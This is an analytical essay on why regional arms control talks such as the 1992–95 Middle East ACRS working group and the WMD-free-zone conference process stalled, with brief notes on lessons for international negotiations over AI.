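# Why regional arms control dialogues collapse, and what agreements on AI can learn from them

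## What regional arms control talks are, and three ways they break down

A regional arms control dialogue is a series of recurring talks among the states of one region, often with outside powers taking part, on limiting weapons or reducing the risk of war. Since the 1970s, rival governments have held such talks in Europe, the Middle East, South Asia and on the Korean peninsula. Most of them said they wanted an agreement, and many had good reason to, since the weapons were expensive and a war would have been ruinous. Yet many of the talks stalled or broke up. The reasons have become relevant to AI since 2023, as governments, including some of the same rivals, have begun to negotiate over it. If the older talks failed because of how diplomats set them up, negotiators on AI can set theirs up differently, but a better agenda will not help much if the talks failed because the rivals no longer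 wanted what an agreement offered.

### Four terms

*Arms control* is military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits the damage if war comes, or cuts the cost of preparing for it. Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) calls this definition, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave in 1961, the most widely used. Rivals can agree to restrain their forces without settling the dispute between them. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations lexicon by Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), reserves the word "disarmament" for cutting forces or banning weapons that states already have.

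Enemies can both gain from arms control. In *No Losers*, Perkovich quotes a secret letter that President Lyndon Johnson sent to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defences, and more missiles to get through any Soviet defences. He added that if he gave way, Kosygin would feel the same pressure, and both countries would pay enormous sums without being any safer. The letter opened the exchanges that led to the first American-Soviet limits on nuclear forces.

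A *confidence-building measure* (CBM) makes a rival's military conduct more visible or predictable without cutting forces. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters between their navies in 1972. In 1975, thirty-five states promised at Helsinki to give voluntary notice of major military activities. Some CBMs also restrict military activity, for instance by capping the number of large exercises. States have accepted these limits less often in large forums than in bilateral or regional ones.

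*Verification* is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish specialist on monitoring nuclear tests, points out in Vignard, Dahlman and colleagues (2010), *Arms control verification*, that people verify all the time, as when they count their change or when conductors check tickets on trains whose passengers are mostly honest. Between states, verification starts with monitoring and technical analysis and ends with a political judgement on whether a party has complied. Because no system catches everything, the American negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if it would reveal a militarily significant breach early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit.

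A *minilateral agreement* is an agreement among a small group of states chosen because they matter to the problem. Naím, a writer on international affairs who promoted the idea, wanted to bring together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. His examples in a Carnegie Endowment (2013) article include the ten largest polluters and the twenty largest consumers of endangered fish. The approach depends on choosing the right countries, because an agreement that leaves out one that matters will not hold.

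### Three troubles, seen through two invented states

Suppose Aren and Borva fought a war twenty years ago. Borva won, and its troops still hold a valley that Aren claims. Borva has twice the population and a large tank army. Aren cannot match the tanks, so it has bought accurate missiles that could hit Borva's airfields within minutes. Both governments worry that one side will someday mistake the other's exercise for an attack, and they accept an invitation to talk.

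They begin with a *sequencing dispute*, a quarrel over which issue comes first or which side acts first. Aren proposes starting with a hotline, notice of exercises and inspectors at the tank bases, and turning to missiles once the two sides trust each other more. Borva wants missile limits at the start. Aren says its missiles are its only defense against the tanks, and it will not give them up on the promises of an army it has never been allowed to inspect. Borva replies that inspections would help Aren choose targets, and that once a hotline has eased tensions, nobody will press Aren to discuss missiles. Both arguments are sound, because whichever side goes first bears a real loss if the other doesn't reciprocate.

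During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. According to the political scientist Walter Clemens, the Americans usually wanted inspection first and disarmament later, while the Soviets wanted disarmament first and inspection "later, if ever". Clemens argues in his encyclopedia article *Arms Control* that each order suited the side proposing it. The United States was an open society with few secrets to lose, and it was often ahead in technology, so a freeze with inspectors favoured it. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy to hide its weak points as well as its strengths, and it gained most from abolishing weapons it did not yet possess. The term "arms control" also caused misunderstanding. *Kontrol* in Russian means checking or counting, so Soviet diplomats understood the term as a plan to count their weapons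 without cutting anyone's.

Aren's neighbour on the other side, Cassel, also has missiles and is hostile to Aren. Cassel is the *missing party*: a state whose forces matter to the agreement but which was not invited, refused to come or walked out. Aren cannot accept a ceiling that suits Borva but leaves Aren outgunned by Cassel. Borva fairly replies that it does not control Cassel's forces, and that waiting for Cassel to join would give Cassel a veto. Cassel, for its part, stays away because it bought its missiles to counter a fourth country.

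In 1950 the United States, Britain and France, then the main arms suppliers to the Middle East, formed a committee to regulate their sales there. Tulliu and Schmalberger record that it broke down in 1955, when the Soviet Union emerged as another source of weapons. But including every relevant state is also difficult. Perkovich argues that in South Asian talks, Pakistan will point to American help for India, India to Chinese help for Pakistan, and China to American missile defences, until the talks need at least five nuclear powers. *Hard Times for Arms Control* (HCSS, 2022) argues that two-sided calculations no longer suffice among the great powers either, citing the first Trump administration's insistence that nuclear agreements include China.

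Talks can also break down over *linkage*, which means making progress in one set of talks depend on another matter, here a territorial dispute over the valley. Aren refuses to sign any limits while Borva's troops stay there, because a stable military balance would make the occupation safe for Borva, and the threat of an arms race is the only pressure Aren has. Borva refuses to withdraw until it knows what Aren has in its missile sheds, because the valley is where its tanks would stop an attack. Aren is asking for a *political settlement*, an agreement on the underlying conflict. Linkage resembles a sequencing dispute, and a party often turns one into the other by demanding that the outside matter be settled first. The practical difference is that arms control negotiators usually have no authority to return territory.

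Douglas (2016), in *The Vicious Circle of Arms Control and Regional Conflict*, described this trap in Eastern Europe. Moldova, Ukraine and Georgia would not consider arms control without the principle that foreign troops need the host state's consent, and that principle brought their territorial conflicts into the talks. But settling those conflicts required the military transparency that arms control was supposed to provide. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a less principled kind of linkage, the temptation to trade an arms agreement for a rival's political concessions.

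None of this proves that linkage is a mistake. Tulliu and Schmalberger describe three views on timing. The first is that arms limits should come early, to ease the rivalry and open the way to a settlement. The second is that limits need a minimum of cooperation, which only a settlement provides. The third is that the two should advance together, with progress on one making progress on the other easier. The right view may well vary from one pair of rivals to another.

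### What counts as collapse

Talks can collapse when the parties stop meeting. In 1991 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council formed a group to restrain arms sales to the Middle East. They agreed on common guidelines and began work on advance notice of transfers, but a dispute over sales to other regions ended the group in 1992. Talks also collapse when a key party leaves, even if the others keep meeting. Germany walked out of the World Disarmament Conference in 1933, and the conference continued until 1937 without result.

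The remaining form is easy to overlook because the meetings continue, even though participants can no longer decide anything on the main issue. The standard example is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a global body. It works under a *consensus rule*, which means any participant can block a decision by objecting. In 2009 its members adopted a programme of work but never carried it out. At the UN General Assembly's *113th plenary meeting* (2011), the Assembly's president, Joseph Deiss, spoke of more than ten years of paralysis. A government that likes things as they are may find this the most comfortable outcome, since it attracts much less blame than walking out.

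### The rival explanation

The three problems concern the design of talks, meaning their agenda, membership and links to other issues. A long tradition holds that design hardly matters. *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms* (Bauer) reports the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". On this view, rivals cooperate when relations are good and they have little to fear, but won't accept limits when relations are bad enough for limits to be useful. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) adds that Americans wrongly assume their adversaries share their goals, and so expect patient reasoning to produce agreements.

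In the example of Aren and Borva, a new government in Borva might decide that it could win a second war. It could hide this by continuing to insist on missiles first, and anyone reading the minutes would think a sequencing dispute had ended the talks. On this account, the troubles are symptoms or excuses, and the cause is a shift in power or political will. That shift can happen without any plans for war. Perkovich argues that negotiated restraint becomes impossible once leaders expect a compromise with a foreign adversary to hurt them more at home than it benefits them.

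The Geneva conference offers some support for this. Deiss observed in 2011 that the conference had concluded difficult negotiations under the same consensus rule in more polarised times, so the rule alone could not explain the paralysis. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, said that the problem lay "not with the vehicle, but with the driver". A Carnegie Endowment (2013) analysis of the UN disarmament bodies found that shorter sessions and grouped agenda items had brought no new substantive agreements. In *A World Rearmed*, Caballero-Anthony (2026) noted that the two largest nuclear powers were operating without constraints for the first time in fifty years, and that no great power seemed eager to change this.

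There are two good replies. The first is that "political will" explains too little. *Breaking the Ice in the Conference on Disarmament* (2023), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that there is plenty of will but it pulls in opposite directions, and that negotiating forums should be built to work in bad conditions as well as good ones. The second, from Perkovich, is that relations and restraint affect each other, so pursuing limits can improve the politics that limits depend on. The Washington–Moscow hotline slightly supports both replies, since the two governments used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, when their relations were not warm.

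The two explanations lead to different expectations, so the individual cases are worth examining. If power and will decide everything, collapses should follow wars, elections and changes in the military balance, whatever the agenda, and even a badly designed agreement should survive while relations are good. If design matters as well, some arrangements should keep working through a crisis that ends others.

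### Few cases, most of them failures

There is little evidence to settle this. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, assembled a dataset of 43 negotiations and agreements since 1945, including both successes and failures, and noted how little empirical work there was on whether arms control is effective at all. Her results suggest that agreements last longer when they contain a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures. Regional dialogues are only part of such a dataset, and they are not independent of one another. The end of the Cold War, for example, changed the prospects of several at once.

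A worse difficulty is that cases picked because they failed cannot show what causes failure. Someone who studies only collapsed talks and finds a sequencing dispute in each may blame sequencing, when successful talks may have had the same dispute. Nelson's account of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in agreement in 1972, describes a dispute of the kind that had stopped earlier proposals. The Americans wanted on-site inspection to check limits on missiles with several warheads, and the Soviets refused. Washington dropped the demand, and the two sides settled for a smaller deal that left out some of the weapons satellites could not count. Each side relied on its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's.

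The failures should therefore be compared with two regional agreements that lasted, the nuclear arrangements between Argentina and Brazil and the arms limits in the former Yugoslavia. If one of the three problems was also present in either case, that problem alone is not enough to cause collapse. Little more can be concluded from two successes. Both agreements may have come after the politics had already improved, as the rival explanation predicts, so the order of events matters as much as the terms.

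### What the AI talks are about

Talks on AI cover both military use and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On military use, *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that autonomous drones in contested areas could follow their programming into an incident a human commander would have avoided, that combat could move faster than people can control, and that armies could cut testing short because they fear a rival will deploy first. It proposes CBMs based on sharing information and giving notice. With frontier models, governments worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it, and about misuse, in which someone uses a model to attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon, for example. Rivals share an interest in preventing several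 of these dangers, just as Aren and Borva share an interest in preventing accidental war. But AI is a general-purpose technology, and much of it is software, which is harder to count than tanks. Private companies also build most frontier models, so a government that can make commitments about its own army may have to pass a law before it can promise a rival anything about those models.

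## The Middle East arms control talks of 1992 to 1995

Between 1992 and 1995, Israel, thirteen Arab states and a Palestinian delegation discussed limiting weapons and avoiding accidental war in the Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) working group. Israeli and Arab officials had never held regional talks on arms control before, and several of the governments did not recognise one another. The delegates drafted agreements on incidents at sea, notice of military exercises, a communications network and regional security centres. Their governments formally adopted none of them, and the group held no plenary after December 1994.

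ACRS had a sequencing dispute, missing parties and linkage all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the collapse. The case is still useful because the talks ran into trouble while Israel was signing agreements with the Palestinians and with Jordan, which suggests that good relations are not enough for arms control talks to succeed.

The delegates agreed to keep no official record, so much of what we know about the talks comes from memory. *An Oral History of the Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group* (Notte and Kane, 2022) draws on online interviews with forty former delegates, a group discussion among about twenty of them, and hundreds of documents, many of which American diplomats had kept. Such interviews are good evidence of what each side believed the other was doing and of where the accounts conflict. They are weaker evidence of motives, because diplomats looking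 back thirty years tend to remember their own reasons favorably. They offer little evidence of what presidents and cabinets decided in private.

The sample is also lopsided. Of the 37 interviewees who agreed to be named, thirteen were American and eight Israeli, but only four were Egyptian, two Palestinian, one Jordanian and one Kuwaiti. None was Saudi or Russian, although Saudi Arabia blocked an important text in 1994 and Russia co-chaired the talks.

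### From Madrid to a working group

The Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, created the opening for the talks. Iraq fired some forty missiles at Israel, and Israelis spent nights in gas masks because Saddam Hussein had threatened to use chemical weapons. Several Arab states were also losing their main arms supplier as the Soviet Union fell apart. In March 1991 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that he wanted shared security arrangements in the region and controls on its most destructive weapons. His secretary of state, James Baker, then spent eight months persuading governments to attend a peace conference, which opened in Madrid on 30 October 1991.

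The Madrid conference produced two sets of negotiations. In the bilateral talks, Israel negotiated directly with its neighbours over a political settlement covering land, recognition and peace. In the multilateral talks, a wider circle of states formed five working groups, on water, the environment, refugees, economic development and arms control. American officials hoped that cooperation on shared problems would make peace look more rewarding. They also expected trouble if it went too fast, since many Arab governments believed Israel had to give up territory before it could have normal relations with them. The multilateral groups were therefore supposed to stay "one step behind" the bilateral talks, as Jentleson, a political scientist who had served on the American delegation, puts it in *The Middle East Arms Control and Regional Security Talks* (1996). Hardly anyone objected to this linkage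 at the time.

Participants still disagree about who thought of adding arms control. Americans told the interviewers that State Department planners had included it before the Gulf War ended. Some Egyptians remember being offered groups on water, the environment and the economy, and asking Baker for a fourth on arms control, which he granted despite his staff's objections. Accounts of the name also differ. According to one Egyptian, Cairo wanted the word "disarmament", Israel wanted "regional security", and the Americans asked Egypt to accept a title that included both ideas. The Americans recall spending almost no time on the title. It combined the two aims without giving either priority.

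### Who came, and who stayed away

Israel joined reluctantly. It expected the Arab delegations to use the group against it, but it depended heavily on Washington and felt unable to refuse. Egypt was much more eager. It had made peace with Israel in 1979 and had no bilateral negotiation of its own, so ACRS gave it a chance to play a leading part, and its diplomats knew more about arms control than any others in the Arab world. Jordan wanted ideas that would support its own peace talks. The Gulf states cared mainly about the Palestinians and judged each proposal by asking, as one delegate recalled, "What does it have to do with the peace settlement?" The Palestinians sat with the Jordanians until May 1993, when they gained their own delegation.

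Five states whose forces mattered were missing from the talks. The sponsors did not invite Iran, Iraq or Libya. Interviewees said this was because nobody could seat Saddam Hussein's officials beside the Kuwaitis in 1992, and Iran would have refused to sit with Israel. Syria and Lebanon were invited but declined, arguing that joining would normalise relations with Israel, which still occupied their land.

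Jentleson thinks Syria's absence hurt ACRS more than it hurt the other four groups. Syria had an army of over 400,000 and more tanks than any other state in the region. When delegates discussed exchanging military data, Israel had to assume that any data it gave the other Arab states could reach Syria, which would give none in return. Some delegates considered negotiating agreements that would take effect only once the absent states had joined. An American who recalled the idea admitted that nobody had worked out whether those states would have to accept the texts as written or could reopen them.

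### Seminars, then two baskets

An organising meeting in Moscow in January 1992 set the rules for the talks. Few Arab officials outside Egypt had any background in arms control, and most of their governments did not want to be seen negotiating with Israel, so the work began as a seminar. American, Russian and European veterans explained how Cold War rivals had used hotlines and rules for naval encounters, and the delegates could listen without stating a national position. Some delegates would not speak to the Israelis, so they put their questions to the American and Russian chairs, who repeated each question and answer aloud.

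The other rules were also meant to reassure participants. Proceedings were confidential. The group worked by consensus, which Israel considered essential because it was heavily outnumbered. Each activity was voluntary, so a government could skip a workshop it disliked.

The talks moved from seminars to more practical work in stages. At the second plenary, in September 1992, the chairs circulated a list of possible confidence-building measures and asked for comments. Only Israel, Egypt, Jordan and Oman replied in writing. At the third, in May 1993, participants approved working meetings between plenaries and visits to a British air base and a NATO exercise in Denmark. At the fourth, in November 1993, the Americans proposed dividing the work into two "baskets", and the regional states agreed.

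The *conceptual basket* held the long-term questions: principles for relations among the region's states, the final aims of arms control, verification, and even where the region began and ended. Diplomats did most of this work. The *operational basket* held the practical CBMs, and here military officers and technicians took a larger part. Countries from outside the region led each subject, on the theory that people trust a mediator with little at stake. (The regional security centres seem to have come up in both baskets.)

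| Subject | Led by | What delegates drafted | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime measures | Canada | An agreement on preventing incidents at sea and a framework for search and rescue | Delegates finished the incidents text in 1995; governments never adopted it |
| Military information | Turkey | Notice of exercises with more than 4,000 troops or 110 tanks; exchange of senior officers' CVs and unclassified publications | Final text agreed by experts, never formally adopted |
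| Communications | Netherlands | A network for messages among the parties, run at first from The Hague and later from Cairo | A temporary network opened in March 1995 with six regional users |
| Regional security centres | Australia | A main centre in Jordan, with smaller ones in Qatar and Tunisia | Experts discussed the mandate in September 1995; no centre followed |

The ACRS communications network came closest to working. It began operating on 27 March 1995, according to a timeline of the talks by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute that helped run the oral history project. It carried little traffic, mostly conference papers, because ACRS was slowing down and no agreement yet required anyone to send regular information. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, by contrast, was useful because both governments expected to need it in a crisis.

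One demonstration of rescue techniques took place at sea, in July 1994. The organisers had planned to hold it off Port Said in Egypt but moved it to Italian waters after Saudi objections, and according to Jentleson only four regional delegations attended. Naval officers found it easier to agree than diplomats did. A Canadian remembered a maritime meeting that stalled while the diplomats quibbled over wording and moved forward again once they had left the room. When the text on incidents was nearly finished, an Israeli admiral told the others that he would have his captains read it and comply. If another navy used the signals in it, he said, "our guys will know what you're talking about". Jones, who had been the official responsible for ACRS in Canada's foreign ministry, confirms in *The Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group* (2011) that some states applied some of the texts informally.

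### Israel's order and Egypt's order

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and it has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five member states renounce them. Egypt had joined, and most of the quarrel in the Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) talks came from that difference.

The Israeli delegates wanted to start with confidence-building measures, then limit conventional arms, and discuss nuclear weapons only after a stable peace. They had substantial reasons. Israel is small, and its planners had to allow for several Arab armies attacking together. It was still formally at war with most of the governments in the room, and Iran, Iraq and Syria were absent. The delegates feared a "slippery slope", in which agreeing to discuss nuclear weapons would bring steady pressure for concessions. They could also cite European experience.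 Briefers at the first plenary had stressed that the major East-West arms agreements came only after political relations had greatly improved.

Egypt's delegates wanted the nuclear issue discussed alongside the CBMs, but they did not insist that Israel disarm first. According to Jones, the least they would accept was a date or a set of conditions for Israel to give up its nuclear ambiguity and join the NPT. They argued that no regional security system could be fair if one member kept nuclear weapons while the others had renounced them. They also thought the best way to build confidence was to deal with the gravest threat. They worried that if the CBMs were finished first, Israel would have less reason to discuss anything harder, because it would already have things it wanted, such as working relations with Arab militaries and meetings on Arab soil. One Egyptian said his country had been willing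 to put off talks on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, "but that later stage never arrived".

Both sides shifted their positions slightly. In September 1992 the Israeli delegation described circumstances in which every state in the region could join the NPT, and in January 1993 Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, a global ban. Egypt had let the operational work proceed, and in July 1993 it hosted a workshop on verification that covered nuclear weapons. Each side felt the other had ignored its concessions. To the Egyptians, Israel seemed to be choosing the easiest obligations by signing the chemical treaty while staying out of the nuclear one.

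Emily Landau, an Israeli scholar, distinguishes two theories of arms control. According to the first, the weapons are the threat, so talks should address them directly. According to the second, states acquire weapons because of their relations with other states, so those relations have to improve first. In *The ACRS Experience and Its Relevance to the WMDFZ Conference*, Landau (2012) writes that the group adopted the second theory and that nearly all the regional parties accepted it. This helps to explain the progress on confidence-building measures. It also means that the Americans, who set the agenda, had largely settled the sequencing dispute in Israel's favour before the delegates had debated it. Jones reports that some Arab states came to believe the process was unfairly biased for this reason.

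The dispute came to a head over a declaration of principles, the main product of the conceptual basket. A meeting in Cairo in early 1994 produced a draft, which the Israeli strategist Shai Feldman thought well of at the time. He noted in *The Middle East Arms Control Agenda* that it covered the parties' priorities, including political relations, mutual confidence and an eventual zone free of weapons of mass destruction. But when the plenary met in Doha that May, Saudi Arabia objected that the text put the multilateral talks ahead of the bilateral ones and amounted to early normalisation. Its delegates also disliked a clause on human rights. The organisers changed the title from "Declaration of Principles" to "Declaration", and later that year to "Statement".

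By the Tunis plenary in December 1994, the Saudi objections had eased and the nuclear question had replaced them as the obstacle. Egypt proposed a sentence committing every party in the region to join the NPT "in the near future", which Israel rejected outright. The two also disagreed on how to describe weapons of mass destruction. Israel would say only that they had the "potential" to promote instability, while Egypt wanted to call them the greatest threat to security.

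### "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed"

Meanwhile, delegates in the operational basket kept finishing texts. They could do so because of a rule that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. When experts completed a measure, they "put it aside" to take effect only as part of a final package. For most of the Arab states, that package also had to wait for progress in the bilateral talks.

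The rule made drafting politically safe. A Gulf official could help write a procedure for naval encounters with Israel and truthfully tell his government that he had conceded nothing. Egypt could let the CBMs advance because they would not come into force without progress on the nuclear question. A Turkish delegate said that his country had brought the idea from the European negotiations, and that delegates would not have concluded the measures without it. An Israeli delegate remembered the rule as an American inducement to Egypt. The texts of 1993 to 1995 are most of what ACRS produced, and the rule was a large part of the reason delegates could produce them.

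It also gave Egypt control over whether anyone could use the CBMs. As the experts finished more of them, Israel and some smaller Arab states had more to gain from releasing them, and the Egyptians liked the imbalance between the baskets less. The whole package depended on its hardest item, which showed no sign of movement. One Israeli interviewee concluded that any future process should make each agreement binding as soon as the parties reach it. That would have prevented the blockage in 1995, but it might also have prevented the drafting, because the Saudis and Egyptians had accepted the work on the understanding that it bound nobody.

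Besides the rule, another obstacle was that texts from the working meetings needed approval from a plenary, and no plenary met in 1995. Willing governments were still free to apply the measures on their own, and at Tunis, Canada and the two chairs urged them to do so with the search-and-rescue framework. The Israeli admiral's promise shows that this was possible, but there were few others like it, which suggests that most governments were not eager to be first.

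### How it ended

The NPT was due for renewal at a conference in April and May 1995, and the United States wanted the treaty's members to extend it permanently. Egypt's diplomats disliked this because it would leave them with much less leverage over Israel, which had never signed. Feldman had warned that the region's arms control agenda was heading towards "a collision of timetables".

According to press reports from February 1995, the Israeli foreign minister, Shimon Peres, told the Egyptians that Israel would work towards a nuclear-free region two years after it had peace treaties with every country there, including Iran. Nabil Fahmy, who led Egypt's ACRS delegation, later wrote that Peres improved the offer a few weeks before the conference on extending the NPT, promising that Israel would join the treaty one year after a comprehensive Arab-Israeli peace. Fahmy says he advised his minister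 to refuse because Peres lacked the authority to make the promise, and that a letter meant to confirm it never came. Egypt did not block the extension, and the conference also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

ACRS experts met through much of 1995, but the Egyptians no longer wanted the practical work to move ahead. In Amman in September, when experts discussed a charter for the regional security centres, Egypt called the plan premature. Other delegates accused it of putting "poison pills" in the draft. Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, was assassinated in November. On 7 December President Mubarak of Egypt assured Rabin's successor, Peres, that Cairo would not press Israel on the NPT for a year, or until an Israeli-Syrian agreement if that came sooner. But he would not let ACRS move forward unless it discussed a zone, and Fahmy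 confirmed this to the Americans by telephone on 20 December.

Landau dates the suspension of the talks to that month. Notte and Kane put the final American decision in the spring of 1996, after the United States had spent a year trying to bring Egypt back. Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the peace process, won Israel's election that May. By then the Egyptian foreign minister, Amr Moussa, was saying publicly that there was no room to discuss regional security "while the nuclear issue remains unsolved".

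### Why it ended

ACRS stalled before Rabin's murder and Netanyahu's victory, though many delegates remember those events as its end. Its last plenary met eleven months before the assassination and less than two months after Israel and Jordan signed their peace treaty. Some Egyptian delegates say they had already concluded at Tunis that Israel would never seriously discuss its nuclear weapons. ACRS also stalled before the other four working groups, which had the same sponsors and the same ties to the bilateral talks. But the change in Israeli politics explains why nobody could revive it. Some delegates think ACRS would have failed by 1996 in any case, and they are probably right, since the other groups faltered then too.

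Jentleson attributes the collapse mainly to Egypt's decision to make the whole agenda depend on the nuclear issue. He doubts that fear of Israeli weapons was the real motive, because an Israeli nuclear attack ranked low among Egypt's immediate dangers and there were other ways to handle the subject. The treaty between Israel and Jordan, for example, set the goal of a region free of weapons of mass destruction as part of a lasting peace. Jentleson thinks Egypt was defending its leadership of the Arab delegations, which Jordan in particular had begun to challenge. He says Egypt blocked a further plenary partly because it was to be held in Amman.

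Landau (2001) agrees about the motive in *Egypt and Israel in ACRS*, an earlier study based on interviews. More and more states came to accept CBMs as the proper first stage, each sign of their agreement made Egypt more hostile to the process, and the two trends reinforced each other. On this account, progress helped to cause the breakdown, and Egypt stayed for three years in talks whose logic it rejected because it had expected the other Arab states to come round to its view.

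The leadership theory is plausible, and some of the Americans and Israelis whom Notte and Kane quote believed it, but interviews cannot settle it. Egyptian delegates deny it and say that other Arab states broadly deferred to them. Egypt had called for a nuclear-free zone well before ACRS existed, so its demands were not new in 1994. A government can also hold a position sincerely and enjoy the standing it brings. Whatever Egypt's motive, it would not release the CBMs without some nuclear commitment, and Israel would not give one.

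Jones puts more weight on how the sponsors set up the group. He calls the nuclear question in many ways the most serious difficulty, but adds that ACRS treated regional security as a branch of the Arab-Israeli peace process, which left out much of what worried its members. Gulf delegates told him privately that Israel did not especially concern them and that they would have liked to explore confidence-building measures with their immediate neighbours, which ACRS never offered. He also finds it very hard to imagine serious talks on a zone without Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which other governments suspected of having programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

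Some states, including Iraq and Iran, were absent from the talks, so Israel had little to gain from an early nuclear commitment, because no promise from Egypt could have covered Iraq or Iran. Their absence cannot explain why the talks stopped when they did, since they were absent from the start. Jones argues persuasively that ACRS could have achieved little, but he and Jentleson were both among the forty people interviewed for the oral history, so their articles and the oral history are not independent sources.

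American pressure might have changed the outcome. Clinton's senior officials took less interest in ACRS than Bush's had, and Israeli and Egyptian delegates both complained that Washington never pushed the other side hard enough. One American agreed with the Israelis, admitting that nobody had told Mubarak to stop. But the United States needed Egypt's help in the bilateral talks and its acquiescence on the NPT, and considered both more important than ACRS.

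*Misremembering the ACRS* (Taha, 2021) argues that policymakers keep returning to the talks as a missed chance for a nuclear-weapon-free zone, even though the talks never produced any mechanism for disarmament. It describes them as part of a wider economic restructuring of the region and a platform for military and commercial ties. The economic argument fits the other working groups more obviously than it fits ACRS, which held workshops on naval signals. The record does support Taha on disarmament. An American recalled that the Pentagon was relaxed about ACRS because "none of our stuff was in play", and the Israeli delegates had joined hoping to keep their nuclear weapons out of the talks.

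Taha also cites a story that Peres liked to tell, in which Moussa asked to visit Dimona, the site of Israel's nuclear reactor. Peres refused, saying that Moussa might find nothing there and stop worrying, which would be a catastrophe. He preferred the Egyptians to stay suspicious, and said, "This is my deterrence." CBMs work by showing a rival more, but Israel's nuclear policy depended on keeping its rivals uncertain, so the nuclear question offered very little for CBMs to build on, however long the talks had lasted. The chance lost when the talks stopped was a smaller one, to adopt rules on encounters at sea and notice of military exercises that the experts had largely written.

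## The conference on a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction

When the ACRS talks stopped, Egypt and the other Arab states took the nuclear question first to the members of the NPT and later to the UN General Assembly. They wanted a treaty that would rid the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of the region's governments have met in New York for a week every year since 2019, except 2020, to prepare one. Israel, which is widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the region, has never attended.

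### A promise without a date

Egypt and Iran first proposed a zone at the UN in 1974, covering only nuclear weapons. Egypt widened the proposal in 1990 to include chemical and biological weapons. The zone became a formal commitment in 1995, in the resolution that accompanied the NPT's permanent extension. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution to win Arab governments' support for the extension. It called on every state in the Middle East to take practical steps towards a zone, and on all NPT members to make their "utmost efforts" to help.

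The resolution set no date and created no forum. Arab governments have since regarded it as what they received in return for agreeing to the permanent extension, although Israel had promised nothing.

In 2010 the treaty's members decided that the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors would convene a conference in 2012, which all the states of the Middle East would attend. Finland agreed to host it in Helsinki, and a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, began consulting governments about the terms. Because the plan assumed full attendance, any state could hold up the conference by refusing to come. Israel had rejected the 2010 text at once, objecting that it named Israel but not Iran.

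In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place that year, citing conditions in the region and the lack of agreement on terms. Arab governments were angry, and in April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of an NPT meeting in Geneva in protest.

### Glion and Geneva

Laajava then brought Israeli and Arab officials together in Switzerland, three times in the village of Glion and twice in Geneva. UNIDIR later published recollections from each side under the title *The Consultations in Glion and Geneva*, by Issacharoff (2023) for Israel, Countryman (2023) for the United States, Kane (2023) for the UN and Al Assad for the Arab League. The sponsors saw these meetings as a way to settle the terms of the conference so that it could finally open, and Countryman called his account "To Helsinki, Via Glion".

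The delegates could not agree on the agenda. Israel wanted the conference to discuss regional security as a whole, including conventional weapons and confidence-building measures. The Arab delegates wanted it to discuss the zone, as the 2010 text provided. This was much the same sequencing dispute as in ACRS, but it now concerned the agenda of a conference that had yet to take place.

The five sessions ran from October 2013 to June 2014. Issacharoff writes that nobody renewed them even though Israel was willing to continue. That is probably true, but being willing to keep talking does not show that Israel was ready to attend the conference. Arab governments had seen the 2012 deadline pass, and they saw more consultations as a way of never holding the conference. Another year of talks about terms would have done Israel little harm, but it would have taken the Arab states further from the only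 date they had ever obtained.

### The 2015 failure

NPT members review the treaty every five years, and by custom they adopt the final document by consensus. At the 2015 review, the Arab states proposed that the Secretary-General convene the conference without a facilitator and without waiting for the three sponsors to agree. Under the final draft, he would have had to convene it by 1 March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada objected, and the American delegation called the deadline arbitrary and the Arab conditions unworkable. Without consensus, members did not adopt any of the document, including the parts on other subjects.

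Sharon Dolev, Emad Kiyaei and Dina Saadallah, who campaign for the zone, give a different explanation. In an analysis in Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on nuclear- and WMD-free zone in the Middle East*, they argue that the five recognised nuclear powers used the zone as a scapegoat to distract from their own failure to disarm. The nuclear powers did benefit from having another subject to blame. But Russia and China did not block the draft, so the charge does not fit all five equally well.

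By this time, Arab support for the NPT depended on progress towards the zone, which in turn depended on a consensus of NPT members, several of whom would not press Israel. *A roadmap for a WMD-free Middle East*, an Egyptian opinion article in Ahram Online, argues that the long impasse has weakened confidence in the treaty.

### The 2018 decision to meet anyway

In 2018 Egypt took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. That December the Assembly adopted Egypt's proposal by 88 votes to 4, with 75 abstentions. Israel and the United States voted against it. Under the text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Secretary-General must convene a one-week conference by 2019 and every year after that until the participants have finished a treaty. He must invite all the states of the region, the three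 sponsors of the 1995 resolution, and China and France.

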